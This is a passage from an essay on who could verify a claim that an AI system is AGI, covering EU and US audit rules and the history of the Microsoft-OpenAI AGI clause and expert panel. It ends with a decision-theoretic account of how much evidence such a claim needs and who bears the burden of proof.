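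The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", but it does not compare the model with people. A recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and many models that meet this condition are not considered AGI.

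US state measures on AI audits include Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill that proposed a public register for AI auditors. A register could help people find a qualified auditor, and a legal duty could give that auditor access, but the auditor would still need a definition of AGI to apply. The arrangements described here concern safety, legal compliance or the auditors themselves, and none appears to make anyone responsible for checking a claim of general intelligence.

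A safety evaluation can produce useful evidence about a claim of AGI. METR, for example, measures how well models complete long software tasks, which such a claim should cover. But safety evaluators choose tasks that could be dangerous, so they are more likely to test hacking than lesson planning. And if they can't tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it is prudent for them to assume that it could. An auditor who applied that rule to general intelligence would confirm AGI whenever the evidence was unclear.

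### The contract that depended on AGI

The best-known plan for outside experts to verify AGI came from a business contract. GeekWire recounts that in 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to its technology. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

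The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used almost the same work-based definition of AGI as OpenAI's Charter, but referred to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". The singular could have mattered in a dispute. A company might argue that a hundred narrow products together outperform people at most work, but the contract required a single system to do so.

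OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had attained AGI. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*, the lawyer Suzy Fulton said that it would often be unusual to leave such a question to a board. She added that the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission and that most of them were supposed to hold no equity in the company. That removed one motive for a biased decision, but it did not give the directors the information they needed. According to testimony that GeekWire cites, two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. Directors who learned of a major release this way were badly placed to judge what an unreleased model could do.

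By 2023 the two companies had reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under that year's agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

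Opacity hardly affects a profit test, because accountants can add up $100 billion without knowing anything about neural networks. But the reported condition was an ability to generate the profits, so someone might have had to judge a forecast before the money arrived. Profit also has poor construct validity as a measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product, while a rival with a more general system lost money because computing was expensive or competition kept prices low. The test makes sense as a promise that investors would get their return before losing their rights, and the companies may never have meant it as a scientific definition.

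In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft moved the final decision on AGI from OpenAI's board to an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

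These terms gave the companies opposing interests in the panel's verdict. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would have kept money it otherwise owed Microsoft. Microsoft would have recovered part of that loss as a shareholder, since it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake that Fortune valued at around $135 billion. The announcement described no way for the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could choose the timing, and the panel would have nothing to verify if OpenAI chose not to declare.

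A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed a definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or its members. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the plan on a podcast, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* concluded that the two men had no shared definition or timeline. Earlier that year, Nadella had dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

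If the panel had received only the work-based definition, its members would have had to choose the list of jobs themselves, and that choice might have determined the answer.

Adding experts does not make up for poor access. Suppose each of five experts has a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent. A majority will then be right 84% of the time. But if all five rely on the same report from the developer, and the report is misleading, they will probably all be wrong. Adding experts helps most when they can run their own tests.

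The October agreement also set limits based on the amount of computing, which would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Computing is a crude substitute for a measure of ability, but two companies can agree on whether a model has exceeded a limit, because anyone with the records can measure the computing used, whatever they think intelligence is.

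Willison records that in February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether it had been reached, were unchanged, but published neither. Two months later, they changed the contract so that it no longer needed either one. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

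Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the panel, so Exame may have inferred this. That would be a reasonable inference, since none of the announced payments or licences now depends on a verdict.

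Neither company appears to have published the panel's members, its test or the access it would have had, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have been independent or competent. If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI that Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel for review, with Microsoft's money at stake. Under the April terms, Greg Brockman could suggest that AGI had arrived without triggering any review. The change removed one financial motive to declare AGI and another to deny it, but it also removed the best-known commitment to have outsiders check such a claim.

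### How much proof, and who should supply it?

The two companies tied several consequences to a single yes or no. The amount of evidence people need, however, depends on what they will do with the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim of AGI is true, given the evidence. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on the claim if it is false, and $M$ the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and not acting has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is better when

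$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

With invented costs, three possible consequences of a declaration would call for very different standards:

| What people would do if they accepted the claim | $F : M$ | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Require the developer to add safeguards | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Let one company stop paying another | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Stop checking the system's work on important decisions | 99 : 1 | 99% |

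If the evidence made the claim 60% likely, it would be reasonable to require the safeguards and end the payments, but reckless to stop checking the work. The 50% threshold in the second row resembles the standard that civil courts use for most disputes, and it suits two companies that stand to gain or lose the same sum. Outside the contract, the public might take "experts verify AGI" as an established scientific finding, even though the panel only had to judge the claim more likely than not. A panel could avoid this by publishing the probability it assigned to the claim, along with separate findings on breadth, autonomy and human help.

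Even knowing for certain that a system was AGI would not be enough for the third row, because most definitions allow an AGI to fail at some tasks, and the task at hand might be one of them.

The burden of proof should normally fall on whoever makes the claim and wants something to change because of it. For a declaration of AGI, that is usually the developer, which chose to make the claim and holds the weights, training data and logs. If the developer withholds them, others are entitled to treat the claim as unproven. They might also count the refusal against it if an auditor had offered a secure way to inspect the material. An independent laboratory that makes the same claim about somebody else's model deserves more leniency because it has never had this material.

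A developer could fairly object that nobody can prove success at "almost all cognitive tasks", so critics could go on demanding more tests forever. To give the developer a burden it can meet, the parties should fix the definition, the tasks, the comparison group and the passing score before the audit begins. This would also prevent the developer from seeing the results and then choosing a target that fits them. OpenAI wants a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but according to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" at that point.

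Once a system has passed a test that the parties agreed on in advance, a critic should have to do more than say that it might have used a shortcut. The critic could point to a task within the definition that the system fails, evidence of contamination, or a flaw in the comparison with people. Otherwise, passing the test would do nothing to support the developer's claim.

People who rely on the claim that a system is not AGI also need evidence for it. If an audit fails to establish AGI, the system may still be AGI, because the auditors may have lacked access or elicited its abilities badly. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could have kept receiving payments because the evidence was inconclusive. That rule is acceptable for payments, but it would be a poor way to decide on safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards on the grounds that its system is not very capable should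 have to show that it tried hard to find out what the system can do. The developer holds most of the evidence in that case too.
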